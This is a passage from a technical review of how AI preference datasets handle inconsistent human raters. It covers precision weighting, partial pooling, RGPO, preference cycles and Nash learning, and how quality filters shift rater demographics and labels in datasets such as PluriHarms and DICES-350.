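Estimating precision seems gentler than removing people, but it can have a similar effect. The usual measure of how much one comparison reveals is its Fisher information. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the formula for a model with one noise level. Adding a rater's precision gives

information about the gap = b² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rater picks the preferred answer. Precision enters as a square because a one-unit change in the gap changes the rater's log-odds by b, and information grows with the square of that change. When two answers are about equally good, p is about one-half for every rater, so information is proportional to b². Four raters with b = 0.5 then count as much as one with b = 1.

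| Gap in value | Information at b = 1 | Information at b = 0.5 | Raters at b = 0.5 who equal one at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.049 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 1.2 |

This weighting is correct and makes the best use of the data if the raters share one set of values. If they don't, the model can treat real disagreement as noise. The weighting also discounts close comparisons the most, and those are where differences in values are most likely to decide the outcome.

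In the two-group example, 60% of the 1,000 raters favor caution by 1.5 and 40% favor bluntness by 0.5. Suppose they also judge an equal number of pairs that differ only in clarity, and everyone prefers the clearer answer by 1.5. All the raters are equally precise, so the groups differ only in their values.

An analyst now fits one shared set of values and a separate precision for each group, with the first group's precision set to 1. With plenty of data, the second group's estimated precision is about 0.40, because its choices about caution fit the shared values badly. On close comparisons, about six of its raters count as much as one from the first group. The fitted values are 1.79 for clarity and 1.13 for caution, so caution seems to matter 63% as much as clarity. The raters' own values average 1.5 for clarity and 0.7 for caution, so the true figure is 47%. A model with one noise level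 for everyone gives 39%, which is closer.

### Giving each rater their own preferences

The remedy is to estimate each rater's own values and only then combine people. Few raters answer enough questions for separate estimates, so statisticians use partial pooling, which moves each rater's estimate toward the average:

pooled estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

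τ² is the variance of real preferences between raters, and V is the error variance of this rater's own estimate. Suppose τ² is 1, the average gap is 0.7 in favor of caution, and one rater's answers suggest a gap of 0.5 in favor of bluntness. If V is 1, then ω is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 0.1 in favor of caution. With four times as many answers, V falls to 0.25, ω rises to 0.8, and the pooled estimate is 0.26 in favor of bluntness.

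*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied partial pooling to PRISM's scores. A reward model first predicted each score, and Raj then estimated a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 raters, to allow for people who stretch the scale or score everything high. The typical prediction error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everyone, 23.7 with separate estimates for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling, 8.6% lower than with the single adjustment. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, partial pooling reduced the error by 9.7%.

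Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, so the method mainly corrects for how people use the scale. A positive slope and an offset can't change the order of a rater's predicted scores, and the share of pairs the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%. Predictions also got worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that pooling pulls raters with few answers most strongly toward the average, and recommends checking the effect on minorities when their views matter to the decision.

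Other methods allow raters to rank answers differently. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, in which all raters share a small set of reward functions but each has their own weights. One rater may give more weight to a function that favors caution, and another to one that favors directness. Once the functions are fixed, very few comparisons are enough to estimate a new rater's weights.

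Homan and colleagues used partial pooling for demographic groups in their multilevel models of chatbot safety ratings. The models covered 252 raters, only ten of them Indigenous. Partial pooling can use information from the rest of the sample to help estimate results for a small group, but it can't recover people who aren't in the data, and the researchers had already excluded 31 raters as unreliable.

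Partial pooling can also allow unequal participation to affect the result again. Suppose the raters who favor caution in the two-group example answered four times as many questions as the others, so that ω is 0.8 for them and 0.5 for the rest. Even if the estimates move toward the correct average of 0.7, the pooled estimates average 0.84. In Raj's procedure, the estimates move toward an average that weights each rater by 1/V. Here that average would be 1.21, and the pooled estimates would average 1.01, almost the same as the 1.02 that came from removing inconsistent raters.

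An analyst can prevent this by weighting raters equally or to match the population, both when calculating the average used for pooling and when combining the results. The final average can use less heavily pooled estimates because random errors largely cancel out over many raters.

Weighting raters equally still doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Without anchors, each rater's estimated gap is the true gap multiplied by the rater's precision, so a rater who is twice as precise counts twice as much in the average. Counting only which answer each rater prefers avoids this but ignores how strongly they prefer it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat the choice among an average, separate estimates for groups, and personal reward models as an open question.

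### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene approach to language model training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which is A, B or a tie. It estimates a confusion matrix for each rater and averages the rater's probabilities of labeling A, B and ties correctly to get a reliability score. It then infers the most likely preference for each comparison and discards the inferred ties.

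RGPO also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, leaving out votes for a tie, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The score s is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the vote is even. In the main version, the training weight is (tanh(s) + 1)/2, so a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

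Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and on part of HelpSteer2. They added it to three methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, using two base models. On MultiPref, it raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with the most common of these methods from 43.7% to 46.6% on a benchmark of difficult prompts. Most of the other results improved too, some by much more, but a few got slightly worse. The win rate of a Qwen model trained with the same method fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on that benchmark.

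The reliability scores may not measure reliability. In MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the file as a stand-in for the rater's identity. Even if every rater were correctly identified, RGPO would, like MACE, give a low score to a sincere rater with minority views.

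RGPO also removes many comparisons by treating them as ties. It does this to 29% of comparisons in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in each under simple voting. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous items that would confuse the model. But raters may have split on some of them because they want different things, and the model then learns nothing from those disagreements.

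### Predicting raters from their own answers

Self-consistency can be scored without assuming a shared true label. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) showed a language model ten of a rater's labels and asked it to predict that rater's other labels. Raters counted as consistent if the model predicted their labels well, even if they disagreed with everyone else. The data were judgments of offensive online comments, not AI preference data.

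The researchers used the score to filter raters, and their preferred cutoff kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in the other. They then had the language model predict the majority label within each political group. For Democrats in the second dataset, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.62 after this filtering, compared with 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth. The two filters flagged quite different people, so predictability isn't the same as agreement. But better predictions after filtering don't show that the remaining labels are more representative.

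The score also depends on what the language model can learn from ten examples. If a rater considers one comment in twenty offensive, there is a 60% chance that the rater marked none of the ten examples offensive. In the larger dataset, comments came in sets of 20, so the score for someone who judged a single set depends on only ten predictions. A project could use such scores to decide how strongly to pool a rater's answers with other raters' answers, instead of using them to decide whom to remove. It would first have to check that the language model predicts the answers of people with unusual views as well as it predicts other people's.

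### Judgments that shift with the rater's state

A precision score treats changes in a rater's answers as random, but they may have a cause. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people judge differently when they are tired, distressed or under strain. In their model, an answer's value depends on the rater's state. If a fraction f of judgments come from people in a changed state that raises their probability of choosing A by δ, the pooled probability of choosing A rises by f × δ.

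For example, if strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the probability of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 points, the pooled probability rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted gap in value rises from 0 to 0.12. Training a chatbot against the reward model can magnify this small gap. The odds of producing the favored answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3.

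Collecting more data doesn't remove a shift that many raters share. Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which reduces the independent information they provide. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their judgments provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

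These numbers are hypothetical, and the paper contains no data from raters. Its evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. If the hypothesis is right, a consistency check would flag a rater who was calm on one occasion and distressed on the other, but pass someone distressed on both. Recording session lengths, breaks and recent exposure to upsetting prompts would let researchers test for such shifts directly.

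*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also starts from the view that people's choices may depart from their values systematically. Its method lowers the precision assigned to comparisons where a cognitive bias probably affected the choice. This adjusts for the circumstances of a judgment without giving the rater a low score overall.

### Cycles from a fixed rule

All the models so far assume that each rater could rank the answers at any given moment. But a person with a clear and stable way of deciding may be unable to rank them. For example, someone might compare three answers in pairs on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and always pick the one that wins on two of those three criteria.

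| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a rater compares answers on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and always picks the one that is better on at least two of the three. Answer A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. The rater will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. This rater would get a perfect score on a repeat test and the worst possible score on a cycle count. Bradley-Terry can only assign the three answers equal values, which predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair. A model with rater-specific noise would therefore tend to give this rater a precision near zero, even though the rater's choices are completely predictable.

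The economist Kenneth May published a similar case in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with the same pattern of strengths as in the table. Seventeen students produced a cycle, all in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule predicts. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions are equally likely whatever a person's values. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 17 cycles going the same way would be about 1 in 65,000.

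In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in repeated choices. He offered people gambles in which a slightly higher prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Many people ignored the small difference in chances and took the higher prize when two gambles were close, but took the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Tversky selected eight people who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session and had each of them choose from every pair 20 times. Most of them had majority choices that formed cycles.

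### Cycles from changing rankings

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that such results don't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. A person might have an ordinary ranking at every moment but change it from one moment to the next. Suppose someone judges the answers in the table by a single quality, chosen at random each time. Accuracy gives the ranking A, B, C; brevity gives C, A, B; and warmth gives B, C, A. Two-thirds of the time this person will choose A over B, and the same is true of B over C and C over A, so the majority choices form a cycle even though none of the three rankings does.

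If people always choose from some ranking, their choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If A is above B and B is above C in a ranking, then A is also above C, so the three terms come to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. No other ranking gives a higher total, so an average over rankings can't exceed 1 either. The person who picks a quality at random scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit, while the person who follows the two-out-of-three rule scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

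Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and ran a new experiment with gambles. They concluded that changing rankings could account for nearly all the choices. Even May's results don't clearly exceed the limit of 1. The pooled shares were 63%, 92% and 47%. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 1.08, and the excess over 1 is smaller than its standard error.

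But passing this test doesn't prove that someone has rankings. If a person with a real cycle makes random errors and follows the cycle with probability p, the total is 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two-thirds, so the test can miss people who follow their cycle less reliably. Michael Birnbaum also objected that the statistical analysis assumes a person's repeated choices are independent. The dispute continues, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more recent work by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues as evidence of cycles in human choices.

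None of these experiments used AI preference data, but they show that a preference cycle isn't good evidence of carelessness. A person can produce one by following a fixed rule or by shifting attention between reasonable criteria.

### Training without a single ranking

Groups can have cyclic preferences even when no individual does, so a developer doesn't have to decide whether individuals really have them. Suppose a third of raters care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about warmth. Each rater can have a stable ranking of responses A, B and C while two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century. Removing raters who produce cycles would not solve it, because none of these raters produces one.

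General preference models allow for such patterns. A reward model scores one answer at a time, whereas a general preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot with such a model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this method treats training as a game between two chatbots, where each does better when raters prefer its answers to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither chatbot can do better by changing its strategy alone.

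Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks B first, because B wins the most votes overall. But a chatbot that always gives B loses to A 60% of the time. At the Nash equilibrium, the chatbot gives A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. No answer wins more than half the votes against this mixture.

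This method can tolerate some raters clicking at random. If 10% of raters do so, the three majorities shrink to 59%, 77% and 68%, but the equilibrium stays the same because every majority's margin over 50% shrinks by the same proportion. A developer would therefore have less reason to remove noisy raters. Habits such as choosing the longer answer would still distort the result. In practice, most versions penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior, so the weaker majorities would change that behavior less.

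Nash learning doesn't protect raters in the minority, though. If 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer to every alternative, then without that penalty the chatbot gives the cautious answer every time at equilibrium. The exception is when preferences form a cycle, which forces the chatbot to mix its answers.

Researchers have since worked on making the approach practical. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one standard algorithm reaches the original equilibrium, without the penalty, if some equilibrium uses every answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that common versions can learn extremely slowly because they try too few different answers, and proposes a version that tries more. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends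 Nash learning to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

Stackelberg learning replaces the simultaneous game with one in which a leader answers first and a follower responds. In the example, the leader would choose B, because its worst result, 40% of the votes against A, is better than the worst result for A or C. The follower would then answer with A. This produces a definite pair of answers instead of a random mixture, and the follower can be used to improve a first draft.

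### Absent preferences and changing ones

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models are possible but don't think they solve the basic problem. A random utility model doesn't distinguish a person who has no preference from one whose preference changes with the context. It may also count as noise an effect of wording or order that the chatbot should not learn. These cases call for different treatment, but the model places them all on one scale of noise.

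The objection is right about a model with a single precision per rater. But a model can include separate terms for the order of the answers, the wording and the rater's state, if the project varied or recorded them. It can also give each rater an offset to represent a tendency to be lenient, which symmetric noise can't represent.

Repeating questions can also help distinguish raters who have no preference on some items from raters whose preferences are weak. Suppose one rater has a gap of 1 on every comparison, and another has a gap of 3 on half the comparisons and no preference on the rest. Both pick the generally favored answer about 73% of the time. But when asked again, the first rater repeats 61% of choices and the second repeats 70%, because the second is very consistent on half the items and random on the others. This difference disappears if the second rater's lack of preference comes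 and goes at random instead of depending on the item.

Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 190 repeated comparisons from each rater, which is more than most projects could collect. A project could therefore find out how often raters in its dataset lack a preference and on which topics, but usually not which individual raters lack one. A filter based on a few repeats per rater can't identify them either. Keeping the answers instead of deleting them at least lets later researchers fit a better model.

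## Who fails the checks

A quality filter changes the mix of raters by age, sex or education when some of these groups fail it more often than others. A project that recorded those traits can then at least weight the remaining raters by them. Who fails depends on the type of check, and the main studies reach opposite conclusions about both age and sex. Most of the evidence comes from economics and survey research, and the evidence on AI preference data comes from two small datasets.

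### Consistent choices in a Dutch panel

Economists can test whether a person's choices are consistent without asking the same question twice. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) did this with a large panel of Dutch households. Two working-paper versions (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2010, 2013) give the details.

The 1,182 participants each made 25 choices. For each choice, they saw a line showing the possible ways to divide points between two accounts, X and Y, and clicked on a spot along it. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, and only one of them would. The slope of the line changed from choice to choice, so that giving up a point in Y sometimes added more than one point to X and sometimes less. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one of the 25 choices, at 25 euro cents a point.

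The test relies on what economists call revealed preference. If someone picks one option when another would have used less of the budget, they must prefer the one they picked. Suppose a budget line runs from 100 points in X to 50 points in Y, and a participant chooses 20 in X and 40 in Y. On another line, from 50 in X to 100 in Y, the same person chooses 40 in X and 20 in Y. The second combination would have used only 80% of the budget on the first line (40/100 + 20/50), so the person must prefer the first combination. But the first combination would also have used only 80% of the budget on the second line (20/50 + 40/100), so the person must prefer the second, which is a contradiction.

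This contradiction is a cycle with only two options. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such cycles of any length. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function in which more money is better explains all of them. The test doesn't require any particular attitude to risk. A cautious person who always splits the points evenly passes, and so does a gambler who always puts everything in the cheaper account.

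Since most people contradict themselves at least once in 25 choices, Choi and colleagues measured how inconsistent each person was. They used Afriat's efficiency index, which is found by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear at 80% of the original budgets, so the index is 0.8. One minus the index is an upper bound on the share of money the person wasted through inconsistency.

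The average score was 0.881, and 23% of participants had no contradictions at all. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659.

With other recorded traits held constant, women scored 0.024 lower on consistency than men, about a sixth of the standard deviation of 0.141. People aged 50 to 64 scored 0.052 lower than people under 35. The most educated group scored 0.026 higher than the least educated, and the highest income group scored 0.033 higher than the lowest. All the recorded traits together explained only 7% of the variation in scores, so it would be wrong to call any of these groups inconsistent. But small differences in average scores can lead to large differences in the share of each group that a cutoff removes. Judging by the published percentiles, a filter that removed the least consistent quarter of participants would have removed about 18% of those under 35 and 33%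 of those aged 65 or over.

The study probably lost some inconsistent people before it could measure them. Another 190 people logged in but quit, and 46% of them were 65 or over, compared with 20% of those who finished. Choi and colleagues used Heckman's model to correct for selection, with the share of recent panel questionnaires each person had completed as the instrument, and the estimates hardly changed.

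### The link to wealth

Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth. Among 517 households, those in which the person who managed the finances scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, with income, education, occupation and family structure held constant. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15 to 19%. The estimate is imprecise (anything from about 3% to 33% would fit the data), but it changed little when the researchers also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk or a measure of conscientiousness.

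Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. If a project removed raters with low scores of this kind and then weighted the rest by income and education, the remaining raters would probably still be wealthier than the public. Few preference datasets record wealth, so weighting usually couldn't correct this difference.

### A small change to the test

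A participant who always put every point in X would get a perfect efficiency score, because the choices would be consistent with one another. But X was often the more expensive account, and since both accounts were equally likely to pay out, there was no good reason to favor it then. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the two accounts swapped and recomputed the score for the combined set of 50 choices.

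The average fell to 0.733. The gap between men and women shrank to 0.011, and neither it nor the income differences remained statistically significant. The education gap more than doubled, to 0.060. Both analyses used the same participants and choices and differed only in how they defined a mistake.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) reports a related experiment that applied a stricter standard to a general sample of Americans. Participants didn't know the odds, and the test measured how close their choices came to maximizing expected utility under some consistent set of beliefs. Men and people with more financial knowledge came closer. Age, education and cognitive ability made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers because earlier work on related tests had found that they did.

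### Supermarket purchases and experiments

If consistency were a general ability, people who score well in one setting should also score well in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, using customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had purchase records for 24 consecutive months and treated each month's spending on meat and vegetables as one choice, made at the prices the customer faced that month. They then recruited 1,055 of these customers for an experiment much like the Dutch one, with 22 choices between two accounts.

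The average efficiency score was almost the same in both settings, at 0.946 for the purchases and 0.941 for the experiment. But a customer's two scores were uncorrelated, and the same was true of three other indexes of consistency.

Scores were more closely related within a setting. Another 302 customers did three tasks in one session: making the risky choices, dividing money with another participant, and buying ham and tomatoes. The correlations between tasks were 0.41 for risk and sharing, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for sharing and food. In the supermarket records, correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19 between pairs of years and ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between pairs of foods.

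This is partly because the supermarket scores are noisy. At the 5% significance level, Chen and colleagues could distinguish 77% of the customers from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Noise in the two measures makes the observed correlation between them weaker than the real one. If 0.15 and 0.41 are rough estimates of how reliably each setting measures consistency, a perfect correlation would appear as √(0.15 × 0.41), or about 0.25, and a real correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.07, which is easy to miss. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general trait of consistency, but a weak one could still exist.

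Chen and colleagues also found that season, time of day, discounts and shopping experience affected consistency in the supermarket, while practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability affected it in the experiment.

Projects commonly test raters' consistency on one kind of prompt and then delete every answer from those who fail. This assumes that consistency carries over to other kinds of judgment. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.41 between tasks done in a single session suggest that it does so only partly, though none of this evidence concerns AI preference data.

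### Attention checks

Attention checks mostly measure whether people read instructions, which takes less reasoning than the Dutch experiment required. Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances reported in 2014 that men and younger people failed such checks more often. Later results have been mixed. The review in Rettig and Blom's *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* includes several studies that found no difference between men and women, and a few that found none by age. Less educated people usually failed more often, although Berinsky and colleagues found barely any difference by education. Almost all of these studies used volunteers or particular groups such as students.

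Rettig and Blom used a random sample of the German population. In November 2018, 4,026 members of an online panel reached a question about a hypothetical referendum on leaving the European Union. The text above the question told them to click on the panel's logo instead of answering, to show that they had read the instructions. The researchers randomly varied the length of this text from 58 to 347 words.

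The pass rate was 79% with the shortest text and 41% with the longest. Preference projects may have a similar problem, since they often ask people to read two long answers before choosing. But failing the check didn't necessarily make an answer worthless, because someone who already had a view on leaving the European Union could skip the introduction and still answer sincerely.

Older people, women and the better educated were more likely to pass. The table compares the German results with those of a filter that removes the least consistent quarter of the Dutch participants. The Dutch figures are based on the published percentiles, and the German figures are based on the makeup of the sample before and after removal.

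| Group | Dutch panel: in the least consistent quarter | German panel: failed the attention check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 39% |
| Women | 27% | 35% |
| Men | 23% | 43% |
| Youngest (under 35; under 29) | 18% | 46% |
| Oldest (65 and over; over 68) | 33% | 39% |
| Least educated | 30% | 48% |
| Most educated | 22% | 34% |

The Dutch consistency filter would remove more older people and slightly more women, while the German attention check removes more young people and men. One plausible reason is that passing the Dutch task depends on quick reasoning about prices, which may get harder with age, while passing the German check depends on the patience to read a paragraph. The pattern for education is the same in both.

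A project that used both kinds of check could therefore end up with raters who are balanced by age but skewed toward the more educated. If the two columns applied to one population and the two kinds of failure were independent, 44% of the youngest group and 41% of the oldest would pass both checks, compared with 51% of the most educated and 36% of the least educated. An even age distribution after filtering would therefore be weak evidence that the filter was neutral.

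### Speed and language

Many projects use speed as a sign of inattention, so Rettig and Blom also tried a cutoff of 300 milliseconds per word. The cutoff and the attention check gave the same result for 83% of people. Another 10% read faster than the cutoff but had followed the instruction, and 7% read slowly enough but had not followed it.

People with high education made up 33% of the full sample and 44% of the fast readers who had followed the instruction. Those with low education made up 16% of the sample and 25% of the slow readers who had missed it. So the speed cutoff wrongly flagged many educated people and wrongly passed many less educated ones. These errors offset each other, and the remaining sample had almost exactly the original mix of education. Comparing only the demographics before and after would have made the speed cutoff look like the fairer of the two filters.

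By the same reasoning, a speed cutoff would probably spare people working in a second language, because they tend to read more slowly. A comprehension check, which asks about the content of a text, would probably catch more of them, including some who had read every word. Rettig and Blom note that comprehension checks can exclude attentive people who didn't understand the text, and that comprehension is related to education. Losing second-language raters could affect AI models. Aroyo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hala Al Kuwatly and colleagues which found that raters' first language affected the performance of models that detect abusive language.

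New members of the German panel were more likely to pass the attention check than people who had belonged to it for four to six years, with odds about 1.6 times as high. If professional raters behave similarly, a check could remove more of the experienced raters. However, Rettig and Blom's review also mentions a study in which experienced respondents were slightly more attentive.

### Implausible health valuations

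Some filters remove people whose answers seem impossible. One such rule cut the English EQ-5D-5L survey of health values from 996 people to 912 by removing people who had valued the worst state of health no lower than the mildest one they saw.

In this case, exclusion must have changed the raw results. Let g be the average difference in value between the mildest and the worst state among the 912 people who remained. That difference was zero or negative for each of the 84 people excluded, so the average among all 996 was at most 912g/996. Removing the 84 therefore widened the average difference by at least 996/912 − 1, or about 9%.

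The exclusion rule has this effect regardless of who was excluded. The published values come from a statistical model, so they may not have changed by the same amount. The wider gap is more accurate if all 84 were confused, but too wide if some of them sincerely refused to give up any length of life. The same kind of effect would occur if a preference project removed everyone who rated an obviously harmful answer no worse than a harmless one.

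### The raters removed from DICES-350

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters who had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. They published the number of raters in each demographic group before and after the removal, so subtracting the later counts from the earlier ones gives the number removed from each group.

| Group | Before | After | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
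| Men | 61 | 47 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 57 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X or older | 31 | 27 | 4 | 13% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 49 | 7 | 13% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed, a gap of 15 percentage points. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 27 points. If sex had nothing to do with removal, a gap at least this large would occur about 2.6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The differences by race and age could easily be due to chance (p-values of about 0.28 and 0.41, respectively).

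Even the result for sex is weaker than it looks, because it is the smallest of three p-values. Multiplying it by three, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, gives about 0.08. None of the 22 Latine raters were removed. This would happen by chance to a particular group of that size about once in 60 times, but it is less surprising that it happened to one of five groups.

Men failed both the filter used by Aroyo and colleagues and the German attention check more often than women did. This match makes sense, since Aroyo and colleagues were looking for signs of low effort. Their filter had little in common with the Dutch test, on which women did slightly worse.

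The removals changed the mix of raters only a little, lowering the share of men from 49.6% to 45.2%. Even if men and women differed by 20 percentage points in how often they called a conversation unsafe, this change would move the average by less than one point. The effect would be larger only if the 19 people removed judged differently from others of the same sex, and checking that would require their ratings.

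### Traits and inconsistency in PluriHarms

The share of raters who fail a consistency check depends heavily on how strict the check is. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for loosely similar prompts, all 100 PluriHarms raters had given at least one pair of prompts scores that differed by 15 points or more, as had 99% of the PRISM raters they could test. A rule that allowed no such differences would remove nearly everyone, even though many of the prompts differed enough to justify different scores.

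Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether personal traits predicted the inconsistency ratio, their measure of how loosely a rater's scores follow the theme of the prompts. Using complete data for 97 PluriHarms raters, they tested race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors. No trait was a significant predictor at the 5% level. They conclude that inconsistency can't be attributed to particular demographic groups, and that simple screening by traits would not work.

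They accept that small effects could exist but say their results rule out moderate and large ones. That claim is somewhat too strong. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's (standard error 0.024), and the standard deviation between raters was only about 0.09 after accounting for the recorded traits. The estimated gap is therefore about half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call moderate, and the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a full standard deviation.

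The PluriHarms analysis could easily have missed differences as large as those in the Dutch panel. Its estimate of the sex difference had a standard error of 0.024, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was about 0.067, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. For Black raters, the standard error was 0.039, so the gap would have had to exceed a full standard deviation. The sex difference in the Dutch panel was about a sixth of a standard deviation. Detecting one that small with the same probability takes about 1,100 people, even in a simple comparison of two equal groups.

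In the same model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation that the traits leave unexplained, and differences between raters for only about 11%. The rest is noise or specific to particular combinations of rater and theme. Some themes contain a wider range of mild and severe prompts, which raises everyone's ratio, so the share for themes partly reflects how Li and colleagues wrote the prompts. But the small share for raters fits the supermarket study, and both indicate that how inconsistent people appear depends more on what they are judging than on differences between them.

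The recorded traits predicted little of the inconsistency, so weighting by them would probably do little to reduce the 13-point gap in harm scores between the more and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms raters.

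## Whether removing raters changes the labels

PluriHarms allows the most direct test on AI data of whether raters removed by a filter judge differently from those it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median inconsistency ratio and found that the more consistent half gave prompts harm scores 13.19 points higher on the 100-point scale. Across all raters, the inconsistency ratio and average harm score correlated at −0.65. With about 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.75 to −0.52, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

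### The size of the shift

Filtering shifts average ratings by 6.6 points, which is the gap between the two halves of the raters multiplied by the share of raters removed (13.19 × 0.5). The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the 13-point gap as the shift.

Few projects would remove half their raters. If the ratios and average scores roughly follow bell curves, removing the least consistent fifth of raters would raise the average harm score by about 2.9 points, and removing the least consistent tenth would raise it by about 1.6.

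Careless clicking could explain some of the 13-point gap, because random scores average about 50 and pull down the average of anyone who otherwise scores higher. But it can't plausibly explain all of it. Even if the more consistent half averaged 70, the other half would have to score about two-thirds of the prompts at random to average 13 points less. They would then average at most 67 on obviously harmful prompts, and all 100 raters together would average at most 83, but the actual average was 92. So the raters with high ratios seem to judge these prompts more leniently.

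### How many labels flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 separating harmless from harmful. They drew from all the raters, from only the more consistent half, and from only the less consistent half. Compared with using all the raters, 17 verdicts flipped with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half.

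Removing inconsistent raters flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. The headline figure seems to include the 11 flips from the opposite experiment as well, since that makes 28 of 150, or 18.67%. A longer version of the paper has the same two counts in its appendix but still includes the claim that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the verdict for "nearly one prompt in five".

The sum of 28 is about the number of prompts on which the two halves disagree. Each half contains about the same number of raters, so the share of all raters who call a prompt harmful is the average of the shares in the two halves. If both halves reach the same verdict, the full group must reach it too. The 17 flips and the 11 flips therefore can't overlap, except through sampling error. The 18.6% is a reasonable measure of how differently the halves judge, but it overstates the effect of the filter.

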